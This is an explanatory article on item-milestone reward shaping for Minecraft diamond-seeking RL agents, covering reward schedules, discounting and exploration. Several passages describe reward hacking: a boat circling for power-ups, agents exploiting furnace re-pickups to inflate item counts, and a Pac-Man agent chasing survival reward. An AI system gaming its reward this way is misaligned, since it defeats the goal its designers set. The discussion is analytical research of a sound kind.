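# Item-milestone rewards on Minecraft's path to a diamond

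## The path to a diamond and the basics of reward

Minecraft is a video game in which a player gathers materials from a world of one-metre blocks and turns them into tools and buildings. Diamonds lie deep underground, and to get one, a player must first obtain eleven other items, nearly all of which depend on earlier ones. Since 2019, researchers have used this task to test reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. A program that acts at random practically never reaches the diamond, so researchers also give item-milestone rewards, which are rewards for obtaining the items along the way.

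Most of the evidence about item-milestone rewards comes from four projects. MineRL is a research version of Minecraft that comes with recordings of human play. Teams competed on it in 2019, 2020 and 2021 to train an agent that could find a diamond, and *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rules of the first contest. VPT is an OpenAI agent that first learned to imitate about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft video and then trained on item rewards (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*). DreamerV3 learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. It was the first agent to collect diamonds without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). Crafter is a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements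 that include collecting a diamond (Hafner, 2021, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*). A later paper, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), presents Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded play.

### From log to diamond

The player begins with nothing. Bare hands are enough to break a tree, so the first item is a log, and logs turn into planks. Some of the planks become sticks, which every pickaxe needs for a handle. Others become a crafting table, a block that the player sets down and opens to make things too large for the small grid in the inventory, pickaxes included. (Breaking leaves also drops the occasional stick, an inefficient route that skips logs and planks.)

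Players break rock with a pickaxe, and the pickaxe's material determines which rock yields anything. At a crafting table, planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone for cobblestone. Cobblestone and sticks make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player must smelt the ore into ingots before using it for tools. This requires a furnace, made from more cobblestone, and fuel, such as spare planks. Iron ingots and sticks then make an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Stone and golden pickaxes cannot, according to *OmniJARVIS* (2024), a paper on an instruction-following Minecraft agent.

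Researchers call this order of dependence the tech tree, and the items on it that they reward or count are milestones. The order is slightly flexible. For example, a player can build the furnace before or after finding iron, although Hafner and colleagues and *VistaWise* (2025), a paper on another Minecraft agent, both list iron ore first.

Quantities matter as well as order. The table gives each recipe and the smallest number of units that leads to one diamond.

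| Item | How the player gets it | Units needed for one diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Break a tree | 3, plus any for fuel |
| Planks | 1 log makes 4 | 11, plus any for fuel |
| Stick | 2 planks make 4 | 6 |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks and 2 sticks | 1 |
| Cobblestone | Mine stone with a wooden pickaxe | 11 |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone and 2 sticks | 1 |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | 1 |
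| Iron ore | Mine it with a stone pickaxe | 3 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt 1 iron ore in the furnace | 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots and 2 sticks | 1 |
| Diamond | Mine it with an iron pickaxe | 1 |

The wood and stone-pickaxe recipes match those in *SoMi-ToM* (2025), a test of social reasoning set in Minecraft. The counts of cobblestone, ore and ingots match those of Baker and colleagues, who worked backward through the tech tree from the final tool. The wood totals are simple sums over the recipes. (Baker and colleagues arrive at five logs, because their list also includes torches and a pickaxe made of diamond.)

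A plan can list every item in the right order and still fail because the quantities are wrong. *BAR* (2025), a paper on a planning agent, describes a plan to make a wooden pickaxe from two logs. Two logs give eight planks. Two of those go into sticks and four into the crafting table, which leaves two, but the pickaxe takes three, so the plan fails at its last step. The problem is worse for a learning agent if its designers reward only the first unit of each item, as Hafner and colleagues do. The second and third iron ore then earn no direct reward, and the agent has to discover that they help it earn later ones.

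### How long people take

OpenAI hired contractors who knew the game and asked them to start in a new world with an empty inventory and make a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes. Baker and colleagues recorded their play at 20 actions per second, counting whatever a player did with the keyboard and mouse in each twentieth of a second as one action. The median time to get a crafting table was 50 seconds (about 970 actions), compared with 1.2 minutes (1,390 actions) for wooden tools and 2.3 minutes (2,790 actions) for stone tools. Players made the diamond pickaxe in fewer than half of the 20-minute episodes, so its median time is above 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

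That last number is often repeated, not quite correctly, as the time it takes to find a diamond. A diamond pickaxe requires three diamonds and two sticks, so it comes after the first diamond. Hafner and colleagues, citing the VPT paper, say experienced players take about 20 minutes to obtain diamonds, while Scientific American (2025) gives 20 to 30 minutes for experts and longer for novices. By any of these figures, a diamond is many thousands of actions from the start.

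The milestones are very unevenly spaced in time. The median player has seven of the twelve items after 2.3 minutes, on making a stone pickaxe. Within ten minutes, the human players in Baker and colleagues' comparison made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes but collected a diamond in only 15%. Finding a diamond after making the iron pickaxe often takes more than 10,000 actions, or over eight minutes of play, mainly because diamonds are scarce. Guss and colleagues put iron at 20 times as common as diamond in the Minecraft world. An agent that has collected eleven of the twelve items may therefore have spent only about half the time it needs to get a diamond.

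### Policies, episodes and returns

A reinforcement-learning agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. When a tree fills the view, a good Minecraft policy would assign nearly all the probability to holding down the attack button. The probabilities are usually close to arbitrary at first, and training shifts them towards actions that were followed by reward.

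The agent plays in episodes, each a run of the game that starts in a fresh world. The rules for ending an episode differ between projects. In the 2019 MineRL contest, an episode ended when the agent died, obtained a diamond, or reached 18,000 steps (15 minutes). DreamerV3's episodes lasted up to 36,000 steps (30 minutes). VPT's lasted up to ten minutes, but death did not end them. An agent that died dropped everything it carried and started again near its original spot in the same world, as a human player would. These differences make it risky to compare the projects' results directly.

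The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1. With γ equal to 1, an agent that receives one point each for a log, a plank and a stick has a return of 3, however long it took. With γ below 1, the same three points are worth more if they come early. Since the world and the policy both involve chance, researchers judge a policy by its average return over many episodes, which they call its value.

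VPT used a discount factor of 0.999 and DreamerV3 used 0.997. Both are close to 1, but the discount compounds at every step, and there are 20 steps per second. For an agent that has just made its iron pickaxe and is 10,000 steps from a diamond, the diamond's reward is worth about 1/22,000 of its full value at 0.999 and less than a trillionth at 0.997. Even a reward that small is better than none in principle, but the agent estimates these values from noisy experience, and so small a difference is likely to be lost in the noise. A nearer reward therefore helps a great deal.

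Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent doesn't yet know. An agent can't learn that logs are rewarded until it has gathered one. With VPT's keyboard-and-mouse controls, an agent already facing a tree must attack for 60 consecutive steps to gather a single log. Baker and colleagues estimate that a random policy has a (1/2)^60 chance of doing this, or roughly one in a billion billion.

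Exploration is harder when rewards are sparse, meaning they come rarely, than when they are dense, meaning they come at almost every step. MineRL offers sparse and dense versions of a practice task called Navigate, in which the agent must use a compass to reach a point 64 metres away. The sparse version gives 100 points only on arrival. The dense version also rewards the agent at every game tick for how much closer it has moved, so it gets feedback from its first few steps. The dense version is an example of reward shaping, which means adding rewards to those of the real goal so that an agent learns faster.

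Rewarding milestones is also reward shaping, but a much coarser form. The twelve rewards are dense compared with a single reward for the diamond, but sparse compared with Navigate's. Hafner and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both describe them as sparse, since thousands of actions can pass between one reward and the next even when the agent already holds everything it needs.

### Wanting diamonds and paying for items

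The drawback of shaping is that the agent trains on a proxy, a measurable quantity that people optimise or report in place of the thing they care about. Here the designers want diamonds, but the agent is trained to collect item rewards.

Goodhart's law is the observation that proxies tend to fail when they are optimised. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the usual wording in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey mostly about language models: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among people trying to find a diamond, the number of milestones reached is a fair guide to how close they are, but it may not be for an agent trained to maximise that number.

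Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions the well-known case of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

Skalse and colleagues also define a proxy and a true reward as "hackable" if there are two policies such that the first has the higher value on the proxy and the second has the higher value on the true reward. Item rewards are a hackable proxy for finding diamonds, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of the twelve items is worth one point, once per episode, with no discount. A cautious agent makes an iron pickaxe in every episode and then stays near the surface, where there are no diamonds. It averages 11 points. A reckless agent heads straight down, finds a diamond in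 one episode out of ten (12 points) and dies with three items in the other nine (3 points each), for an average of 3.9. The cautious agent scores nearly three times as high on item rewards, but only the reckless agent ever finds a diamond.

This should not count too heavily against item rewards, because almost every proxy fails the same test. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards scores all policies equally. Failing the test shows that a bad trade is possible, not that training will lead an agent into one. The cautious agent above might well be a stage on the way to a better one, since an agent that reliably makes iron pickaxes has the tool it needs to mine a diamond if it comes across one.

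*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition that seems to suit Minecraft better. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts an agent as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy had. An imitator of human play would be a natural base policy here. By that standard, an agent that collects many item rewards but finds no diamonds is stuck, but not yet reward hacking, if the imitator found none either. An agent that used to find diamonds and stopped because other items earned more reward would be a clear case of reward hacking.

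Which of these happens depends a good deal on the reward schedule, meaning the rules for which items earn a reward, how large it is, how often it is given, and which game event triggers it. MineRL, VPT and DreamerV3 reward nearly the same chain of items, but on different schedules.

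## What each item pays

A reward schedule also depends on what ends the episode, because the agent can't earn anything afterwards. In Treechop, one of MineRL's practice tasks, the agent starts in a forest with an iron axe and earns one point per log. The episode ends when the agent has 64 logs, according to *General Information*, MineRL's documentation page for the tasks, so no agent can score more than 64.

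The table lists the reward for each item in the three diamond projects. In MineRL and DreamerV3, only the first unit of an item earns a reward in each episode. In VPT, every unit up to the cap earns a reward.

| Item | MineRL | DreamerV3 | VPT, per unit | VPT, cap | VPT, total at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 1 | 1/20 | 20 | 1 |
| Stick | 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 |
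| Crafting table | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 16 | 1 | 1/11 | 11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | – | – | 2/5 | 5 | 2 |
| Torch | – | – | 1/8 | 16 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 1 | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 1 | 4/3 | 3 | 4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1 | 8/3 | none | no limit |
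| Diamond pickaxe | – | – | 8 | none | no limit |

### MineRL's doubling rewards

Guss and colleagues give the MineRL values for the 2019 contest. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) gives the same values for 2020. MineRL's documentation matches both papers, though they list "stone" where it lists cobblestone. The 2021 contest kept the task, and AIcrowd's *neurips 2021 minerl competition* page describes a high reward for the diamond and smaller auxiliary rewards for other items.

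The rewards roughly double from one item to the next, with two ties. Sticks and crafting tables both earn 4 points, and stone pickaxes and furnaces both earn 32. In each pair, a player can make either item first. The diamond earns four times as much as the iron pickaxe and almost twice as much as the eleven earlier items combined, which add up to 547 points. An agent that collects all twelve items scores 1,571.

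The contest also used these numbers to score agents. The organisers planned to average each agent's total over 500 episodes in 2019 and used 200 in 2020. The 2020 rules barred teams from designing their own reward functions by hand. A team could add a curiosity reward, which an agent earns for reaching unfamiliar situations, but not a bonus for encountering a specific object. People who recorded demonstrations for MineRL received in-game currency in proportion to the reward they collected.

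Because the values are so unequal, an average score can be hard to interpret. An agent that collects everything up to the stone pickaxe and furnace in every episode averages 99 points. An agent that collects all twelve items in one episode out of 16, and nothing in the rest, averages 98, but only this second agent ever finds a diamond. With DreamerV3's rewards, the first agent would average 8 points and the second 0.75.

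### MineRL's Dense tasks

MineRL also has a task called ObtainDiamondDense. The starting conditions, item list and reward values are the same, but according to the documentation the agent receives the reward "every time it obtains an item". The iron-pickaxe task, which uses the same list without the diamond, also has both versions. Teams could train on the Dense tasks, but the organisers evaluated agents only on the version that rewards each item only once.

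Dense rewards fix one weakness of one-time payments, since the second and third ingots for the iron pickaxe each earn another 128 points.

Rewarding every unit, rather than only the first of each item, also makes the diamond a smaller part of the total. An agent that collects only the minimum needed for one diamond earns 176 points instead of 16 for its eleven cobblestones, and 384 instead of 128 for its three ingots. All the items before the diamond then come to 1,133 points instead of 547, so the diamond's share falls from 65% to 47%. Collecting more of these items reduces it further. There is no cap, so 64 cobblestones earn 1,024 points, as much as a diamond.

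The 2020 contest used an obfuscated version of the task, which replaced the names of items and actions with unlabelled numbers so that teams couldn't write Minecraft-specific rules. A participant pointed out that the documentation described the Dense and ordinary obfuscated tasks identically, with rewards for every unit in both. In the forum thread *The difference between ObtainDiamondVectorObf and ObtainDiamondDenseVectorObf*, the organisers said this was an error and that the ordinary task rewarded each item only once.

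The software had a more serious fault. In another thread, *How is the "reward" on leaderboard page computed?*, a participant noticed that the leaderboard scores were even numbers. A log earns 1 point and every other reward is even, so if each reward is given only once, an agent that has gathered a log should finish an episode with an odd total. Participants then found that a log was earning 2 points and that they could earn rewards for the same item repeatedly. An organiser replied that the rewards should be "one time only" and that the live scores were double what they should be.

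A participant in a third thread, *It seems the server is using ObtainDiamondDense env for evaluation*, reported scores of up to 8 or 10 from an agent that had no crafting action. This should have been impossible because almost every item after the log has to be crafted or mined with a crafted tool. These reports are informal, but the organisers accepted that repeated rewards were a bug. While the bug lasted, agents were rewarded on a schedule that matched neither documented version.

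### DreamerV3's equal rewards

Hafner and colleagues kept MineRL's twelve items and one-time rewards but made every item worth one point so that the return would be easy to interpret. An agent with an average undiscounted return of 7 reaches about seven milestones per episode, and the tech tree largely determines which seven.

When each item is rewarded only once per episode, an agent needs a record of what it has already collected. Its current inventory may not provide one, because an agent that has earned the point for its first log may have since turned that log into planks. Hafner and colleagues therefore give the agent counts of both what it holds now and the most it has held of each item since the episode began. Of these, MineRL's documentation lists only the current inventory among the agent's observations.

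DreamerV3's schedule includes one reward unrelated to items. The agent loses 0.01 points for each heart of health it loses and gains 0.01 for each heart it recovers. Hafner and colleagues say they did not investigate whether this helps. But *Minecraft Diamond Env*, the documentation for the released version of the environment, gives the reward as 0.01 per health point, which would be 0.02 per heart, since a heart is two health points.

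The discrepancy makes little difference to the total. An agent starts with all ten hearts, so it can't recover more health than it loses, and dying lowers the total by at most 0.2 points. An agent that reaches only eleven milestones therefore can't score above 11, so a return of 11.1 or higher, the threshold used in the documentation, proves that the agent has collected a diamond.

### Episodes that ended before the diamond

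Under MineRL's written rules, an episode ends when the agent obtains a diamond. Hafner and colleagues tested the software by playing it themselves and found that the episode instead ended when the agent broke the diamond ore. When a player breaks the ore, the diamond sometimes goes straight into the inventory and sometimes lands on the ground. If it landed on the ground, the episode ended before the agent could pick it up, so the agent received no reward for it.

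With MineRL's values, an agent that had collected everything else would score 547 in such an episode, despite having done nearly all the work for 1,571. The effect on learning could be worse, because the agent broke the right block with the right tool but could learn only that breaking diamond ore earns nothing and ends the game. An agent that reaches diamond ore only once in hundreds of episodes has few chances to learn this step and needs most of them to be rewarded.

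Hafner and colleagues say that "many successful episodes" ended this way, but they don't give a number. Earlier results from the original software may therefore undercount diamonds by an unknown amount. The fault also complicates comparisons between DreamerV3 and earlier agents, because DreamerV3 trained in an environment without it.

The fix was to remove the early ending, so DreamerV3's episodes continue after the ore breaks, until the agent dies or runs out of time. Another possible fix would have been to end the episode only when the diamond was in the inventory. MineRL's toolkit for building new tasks can end an episode when the agent possesses a chosen item.

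The event that triggers a reward also needs careful definition. A program has to detect "obtaining an item" through a specific signal, such as a block breaking or an inventory count going up. But the count can also go up when a player puts down a furnace and picks it up again, and agents have exploited gaps like this one.

### How VPT's designers built their list

Baker and colleagues worked backward through the tech tree from VPT's target, a diamond pickaxe. They listed the pickaxe, then the three diamonds and two sticks needed to make it, then the iron pickaxe needed to mine the diamonds, and so on down to logs. This also gave them quantities, such as the cap of eleven cobblestones.

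The rewards also cover some things that a sensible player would want. Coal is a good fuel for smelting iron and an ingredient in torches, which light caves and stop enemies from appearing nearby. The recipes require five logs, but the agent earns rewards for up to eight, because spare logs can serve as fuel or replace a lost crafting table.

Baker and colleagues chose these additions by guessing what would be useful, based on what people would expect to need, and did not revise the list to match what the agent did. They report that the trained agent rarely collected the extra logs, placed the torches or used coal as fuel, so the schedule rewards some things that contributed little to finding diamonds.

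The amounts come from two rules. First, each item gets a base reward that depends on how late a player usually obtains it. The base is 1 for wood and stone items, 2 for items that require coal, 4 for items that require iron, and 8 for diamonds and diamond pickaxes. Second, the base reward is divided by the number of units that count:

reward per unit = base reward ÷ quantity

Iron ore has a base reward of 4 and a quantity of 3, so each piece is worth 4/3 of a point. A crafting table has a base reward of 1 and a quantity of 1, so it is worth 1 point.

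The division is meant to stop the agent from overvaluing items it needs in bulk. Without it, 20 planks would earn 20 times as much as a crafting table. Baker and colleagues say this can cause an agent to concentrate on planks at the expense of making a table. With the division, all 20 planks together earn one point, the same as the table.

VPT's schedule is a compromise between MineRL's two versions. It rewards the second and third iron ore, as the Dense task does, but unlike that task it gives no reward for a fourth or any after that.

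Only diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no cap, because Baker and colleagues wanted the agent to keep going after its first diamond pickaxe. They still needed a quantity for the division, so they used three for diamonds and one for the pickaxe. A single diamond therefore earns 8/3 points (about 2.67), less than the 4 points for an iron pickaxe. The agent is known for finding diamonds, but this lower reward fits better with the goal of making a diamond pickaxe. Three diamonds and the pickaxe together earn 16 points.

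In preliminary experiments, Baker and colleagues gave every item a base reward of 1. If they also divided the diamond's reward by three in those experiments, the thirteen items before it would have been worth 13 points together and the first diamond a third of a point, or 2.5% of the total. They later raised the rewards for later items, but they also changed other training settings, so comparing the two sets of experiments can't show how much the higher rewards helped.

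### The diamond's share of the reward

The totals of 1,571, 12 and 26.67 points can't be compared directly. Doubling every reward in a schedule doubles the value of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the best policy depends on the proportions between rewards. (The absolute size can still affect how well a learning algorithm works. Baker and colleagues rescale the returns that VPT learns to predict for this reason.)

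The next table shows how each schedule divides its rewards, up to and including the first diamond. It leaves out DreamerV3's small health reward and assumes that a VPT agent reaches every cap.

| Items | MineRL | DreamerV3 | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone items, including the furnace | 99 (6%) | 8 (67%) | 8 (30%) |
| Coal and torches | – | – | 4 (15%) |
| Iron ore, iron ingots and iron pickaxe | 448 (29%) | 3 (25%) | 12 (45%) |
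| First diamond | 1,024 (65%) | 1 (8%) | 2.67 (10%) |
| Total | 1,571 | 12 | 26.67 |

DreamerV3 and MineRL differ most in how they reward the beginning of the tech tree. An agent that masters wood and stone but never finds iron gets two thirds of the available reward in DreamerV3 and about a sixteenth in MineRL. A return of 8 out of 12 in DreamerV3 may look like good progress towards a diamond, even though the agent has barely begun the slow part of the task.

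VPT's 10% depends on how much the agent gathers before the diamond. An agent that skips coal and torches and gathers only the minimum of everything else earns about 18.3 points before the diamond, which raises the diamond's share to 13%. If the count continues to the diamond pickaxe, VPT's real goal, the three diamonds and the pickaxe account for 16 of 40 points, or 40%. VPT's schedule therefore puts more weight on the end of its task than the first diamond's share suggests, though still less than MineRL's does.

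These proportions can change which policy is best, because they determine how much an agent gains by going after a diamond instead of something safer. But they overstate the diamond's influence on an agent that discounts later rewards. With VPT's discount factor, even MineRL's 1,024 points would shrink to about 0.05 for a diamond 10,000 steps away, a twentieth of the reward for an immediate log. The diamond would be worth more than one point only within about 6,900 steps, or just under six minutes of play.

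## How item rewards make exploration possible

An agent rewarded only for a diamond must come across one before it can learn that diamonds are worth anything. It must then connect that reward with choices it made thousands of steps earlier, such as gathering enough wood. Item rewards ease both problems, but they help much less near the end of the path than earlier.

### Finding a diamond by chance

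Divide the path into twelve stages, one for each item. Assume that an untrained agent that has completed the earlier stages has a one-in-ten chance of completing the next one in the same episode. (These odds are invented, and far too generous for some items.) The agent gets a diamond only if it completes all twelve stages in one episode, which has a probability of

(1/10)^12 = 1/10^12

so the average wait is a trillion episodes. At ten minutes each, that is about 19 million years of play. VPT's training, by comparison, took about 1.4 million episodes. Until the first diamond, every episode has a return of zero, so the agent can't tell its better attempts from its worse ones.

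Now reward every item. The agent waits ten episodes on average for its first log. If it learns from that reward to gather a log every time, it begins each later episode with the first stage as good as done, and it waits another ten episodes on average for its first planks. The same happens at each stage, so the total expected wait is

12 × 10 = 120 episodes

plus the time it takes to master each skill. More generally, with n stages that each have a chance p, item rewards cut the wait from 1/p^n to n/p. The chances multiply when the agent needs all its luck in one episode, but the waits only add up when it can learn one stage at a time.

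The estimate of a trillion episodes depends on luck at one stage not affecting luck at the next. But real worlds differ, and a forest next to a cave is easier at nearly every stage than a desert. Suppose the chance per stage is 19% in half of all worlds and 1% in the other half. The average is still one in ten, but a full chain now happens about once in 900 million episodes, almost always in an easy world. That is about a thousand times more often than once in a trillion, but 900 million episodes is still hundreds of times more than VPT's training used.

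The figure of 120 is correct only if the agent learns each skill from a single success and then never fails at it. If it completes each learned stage 90% of the time, the expected wait rises to about 230 episodes. At 50% it is about 41,000, because the agent seldom gets far enough to try anything new. If the agent never fails at what it has learned but needs 100 successes to learn each stage, the wait is at most 12,000 episodes. All of these waits are far shorter than a trillion episodes, so the case for item rewards doesn't depend on the exact assumptions.

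The stages also differ in difficulty. If eleven of them have a one-in-ten chance of success per episode and the twelfth has a one-in-a-million chance, the expected wait is 1,000,110 episodes, nearly all of it spent on the twelfth. Adding more rewards among the easy stages would barely shorten that wait.

### Learning from a reward that comes late

To learn from finding a diamond, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions helped. Discounting makes this harder for earlier actions, because a reward that comes n steps after an action is weighted by γ^n. The table shows how quickly this weight falls with the discount factors of VPT (0.999) and DreamerV3 (0.997).

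| Delay in steps | Playing time | Weight in VPT | Weight in DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 50 seconds | 0.37 | 0.050 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 minutes | 0.050 | 0.00012 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 minutes | 0.000045 | 9 × 10^-14 |

The discount factors of VPT and DreamerV3 differ by only 0.002, but the weights they give a reward 10,000 steps away differ by a factor of about 500 million. VPT's weight halves for every 35 seconds of play before the reward, and DreamerV3's halves for every 12 seconds.

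One of DreamerV3's training settings gives a sense of how small the last number is. To keep the agent exploring, Hafner and colleagues add a bonus for varied actions and multiply it by 0.0003. One point for a diamond 10,000 steps away is worth about three billion times less than that multiplier. (The comparison is rough, since the size of the bonus also depends on how varied the actions are.)

With a discount factor closer to 1, such as 0.9999, a reward 10,000 steps away would keep a weight of 0.37. But the agent would then judge each action by several minutes of later events, many of them due to chance, so it would need far more experience to tell a good action from a lucky one.

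Item rewards avoid this trade-off for most of the path by giving early choices a nearby reward. An agent that starts attacking a tree is about 60 steps from a log, so the log's reward has a weight of 0.94 in VPT and 0.84 in DreamerV3. The agent can therefore learn to gather wood without ever having obtained a diamond.

Item rewards don't help in the same way after the iron pickaxe, because no milestone breaks up the long stretch from there to the diamond. An agent has to learn that stretch backward from the end. It can first learn that visible diamond ore is valuable, then that the depths where it tends to see ore are valuable, and so on. DreamerV3 works roughly like this. It practises on imagined sequences of only 16 steps, and a component called the critic estimates the return from later steps.

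Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, calculate how much intermediate rewards speed up this backward spread. They study value iteration, a planning method that starts by giving every state a value of zero and then repeatedly updates all of them with the rule

new value of a state = the highest, over all actions, of (reward + γ × old value of the next state)

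With a reward only at the goal, the first update gives a positive value to states one step away, the second to states two steps away, and so on. In one example, a small maze, the start is eight steps from the goal, so eight updates pass before the agent has a reason to set off in the right direction. The maze has two checkpoints that the agent must pass in order and only once. If the checkpoints also carry rewards, three updates are enough, because the next reward is never more than three steps away.

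The items on the tech tree are much like these checkpoints, since the agent has to obtain them in a nearly fixed order and earns each reward only once. But Zhai and colleagues' result depends on the longest stretch between rewards, which in Minecraft is the last one. If a diamond takes 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, and the last stretch takes 10,000 of them, item rewards cut the number of updates by only a little more than half.

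That estimate covers only the delay. Value iteration updates every state whether or not an agent has visited it, so it doesn't have to discover anything. The proof also assumes a deterministic world. For an agent that learns by playing, item rewards probably help more with discovery than with the delay.

### What item rewards need in order to work

Item rewards reduce the number of episodes from a trillion to 120, as calculated above, only if three conditions hold. The next item must be close enough to what the agent already does that it can find the item by exploring, the agent must keep its earlier skills, and the item must lie on the path to the diamond.

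For an agent that acts at random, a reward for logs is no more useful than a reward for diamonds, because the agent will almost certainly never receive either. Baker and colleagues estimate that a random policy facing a tree has a 1 in 2^60 chance of attacking for long enough to gather a log. Even if such a policy had faced a tree at every one of the 16.8 billion steps in VPT's training, its chance of gathering a single log would have been less than one in 60 million.

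Fairly small changes in behaviour can make the log obtainable. The estimate assumes that the policy attacks on half of its steps. A policy that attacks on 90% of them gathers a log in about one in 560 attempts, and one that attacks on 95% does so in about one in 22. Two projects made the first item obtainable through something other than the reward. VPT started from a policy that had learned from human play and already gathered logs. Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break, because an agent whose actions are partly random struggles to hold a key down.

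Training a neural network on one task can erase what it learned on another, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Item rewards offer some protection because the agent earns the reward for a log again in every episode, which keeps reinforcing that skill. They don't protect skills that a pretrained policy has but hasn't yet been rewarded for, such as smelting. In a VPT run without a safeguard against forgetting, the agent never got past the crafting table.

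An item is on the path if obtaining it brings the agent closer to the diamond. Zhai and colleagues tested a similar distinction in a small version of Pac-Man, where the agent wins by eating all the food and loses if a ghost catches it. The agent received 10 points for winning and −10 for losing. They varied the rewards for eating a piece of food and for surviving a step, and measured how often the agent won after different amounts of training.

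| Points per piece of food | Points per step survived | Wins after 500 episodes | Wins after 1,000 | Wins after 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Food rewards made learning much faster, but the agent without them had nearly caught up after 2,500 episodes. This version of the game is small enough that an agent sometimes wins by chance, so it can learn without food rewards. Reaching a diamond by chance takes far longer, so an agent might not learn to do it at all without similar rewards.

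The survival reward had the opposite effect. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught it. An agent must survive to win, but a reward for something necessary can still do harm if the agent can earn it without making progress.

### Narrowing the search

Item rewards also help the agent learn which items it can ignore. Without this guidance, it has no reason to prefer planks to flowers. Minecraft has more than 400 items and over 350 crafting recipes, according to Hafner and colleagues, but only twelve of the items count as milestones.

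Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, analyse how much a search can shrink when the agent has this sort of guidance. Their agent receives a rough estimate of V*(s), the best return obtainable from each state s. The estimate, Ṽ(s), can be too low, but only by a factor of β at most:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s)

The agent's exploration method adds a bonus for rarely visited states. The estimate scales this bonus, so less promising states get a smaller one, and also caps the value the agent can assign to a state. Once the agent identifies an action as worse than an alternative, it stops taking that action and no longer explores regions it could reach only that way.

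Gupta and colleagues measure regret, the total return the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. They prove an upper limit on regret whose main term depends on the number of states that can't be ruled out using the estimate, rather than on the number of states in the world. A good estimate also makes the limit less sensitive to the length of the episode.

The simulations used small mazes. In one, the agent started between two corridors, only one of which led to the goal. Guidance let it skip about half the maze, so it learned much faster. In a maze with a single corridor, there was little to skip, and the gain was much smaller. Less accurate estimates slowed learning considerably in the corridors, but in an open grid with many routes to the goal, they did little harm until they became very inaccurate.

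The proof doesn't cover item rewards directly, because it assumes guidance in every state, while an item reward arrives only when the agent obtains the item. By analogy, though, item rewards should help most where the agent has many irrelevant things to do, as at the start of a Minecraft episode. They give less direction to an agent that already has an iron pickaxe, because until it finds its first diamond, it earns no more for digging down than for wandering across the surface.

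### Training with and without rewards for earlier items

The most direct test is to train the same algorithm twice, once with a reward only for the diamond and once with rewards along the way. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) did this in Craftium, a research platform that resembles Minecraft but runs on a different game engine. The agent had to gather wood, stone, iron and a diamond, in that order.

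They specified the intermediate rewards with a reward machine, which is a small diagram of stages that keeps track of how far the agent has got. It has four main parts:

- a set of stages, such as "has no wood yet" and "has wood but no stone"
- a labelling function, which is code that checks the game for events such as collecting wood
- a transition rule, which gives the next stage for each combination of current stage and event
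- a reward rule, which sets the reward for each transition

In the Craftium reward machine, wood earns 0.25 points, stone 0.5, iron 0.75 and the diamond 1.25. Collecting wood moves the machine to its second stage, where only stone earns points. The language model GPT-4o wrote the machine from a description of the task, and nobody had to correct it. MineRL's one-time rewards also amount to a reward machine, with a stage for each set of items the agent could already have obtained.

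Both agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 10 million steps, and the results are averages over three runs. The discount factor of 0.99 reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to 0.00004 of its value, which made late rewards even harder to learn from than in VPT or DreamerV3. The agent with only the diamond reward made almost no progress, while the agent with the reward machine consistently learned the whole sequence.

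This is good evidence, with some weaknesses, that intermediate rewards can determine whether an agent learns. Creus Castanver and colleagues show the result as a learning curve and don't give success rates in the text. The agent with intermediate rewards also received an encoded description of its current subgoal, which the diamond-only agent did not, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. They tested the rewards and descriptions separately in a set of grid-world tasks. With the rewards alone, an agent learned several tasks, though not as well as with both, while the descriptions alone helped only a little. The rewards therefore probably explain much of the difference in Craftium too.

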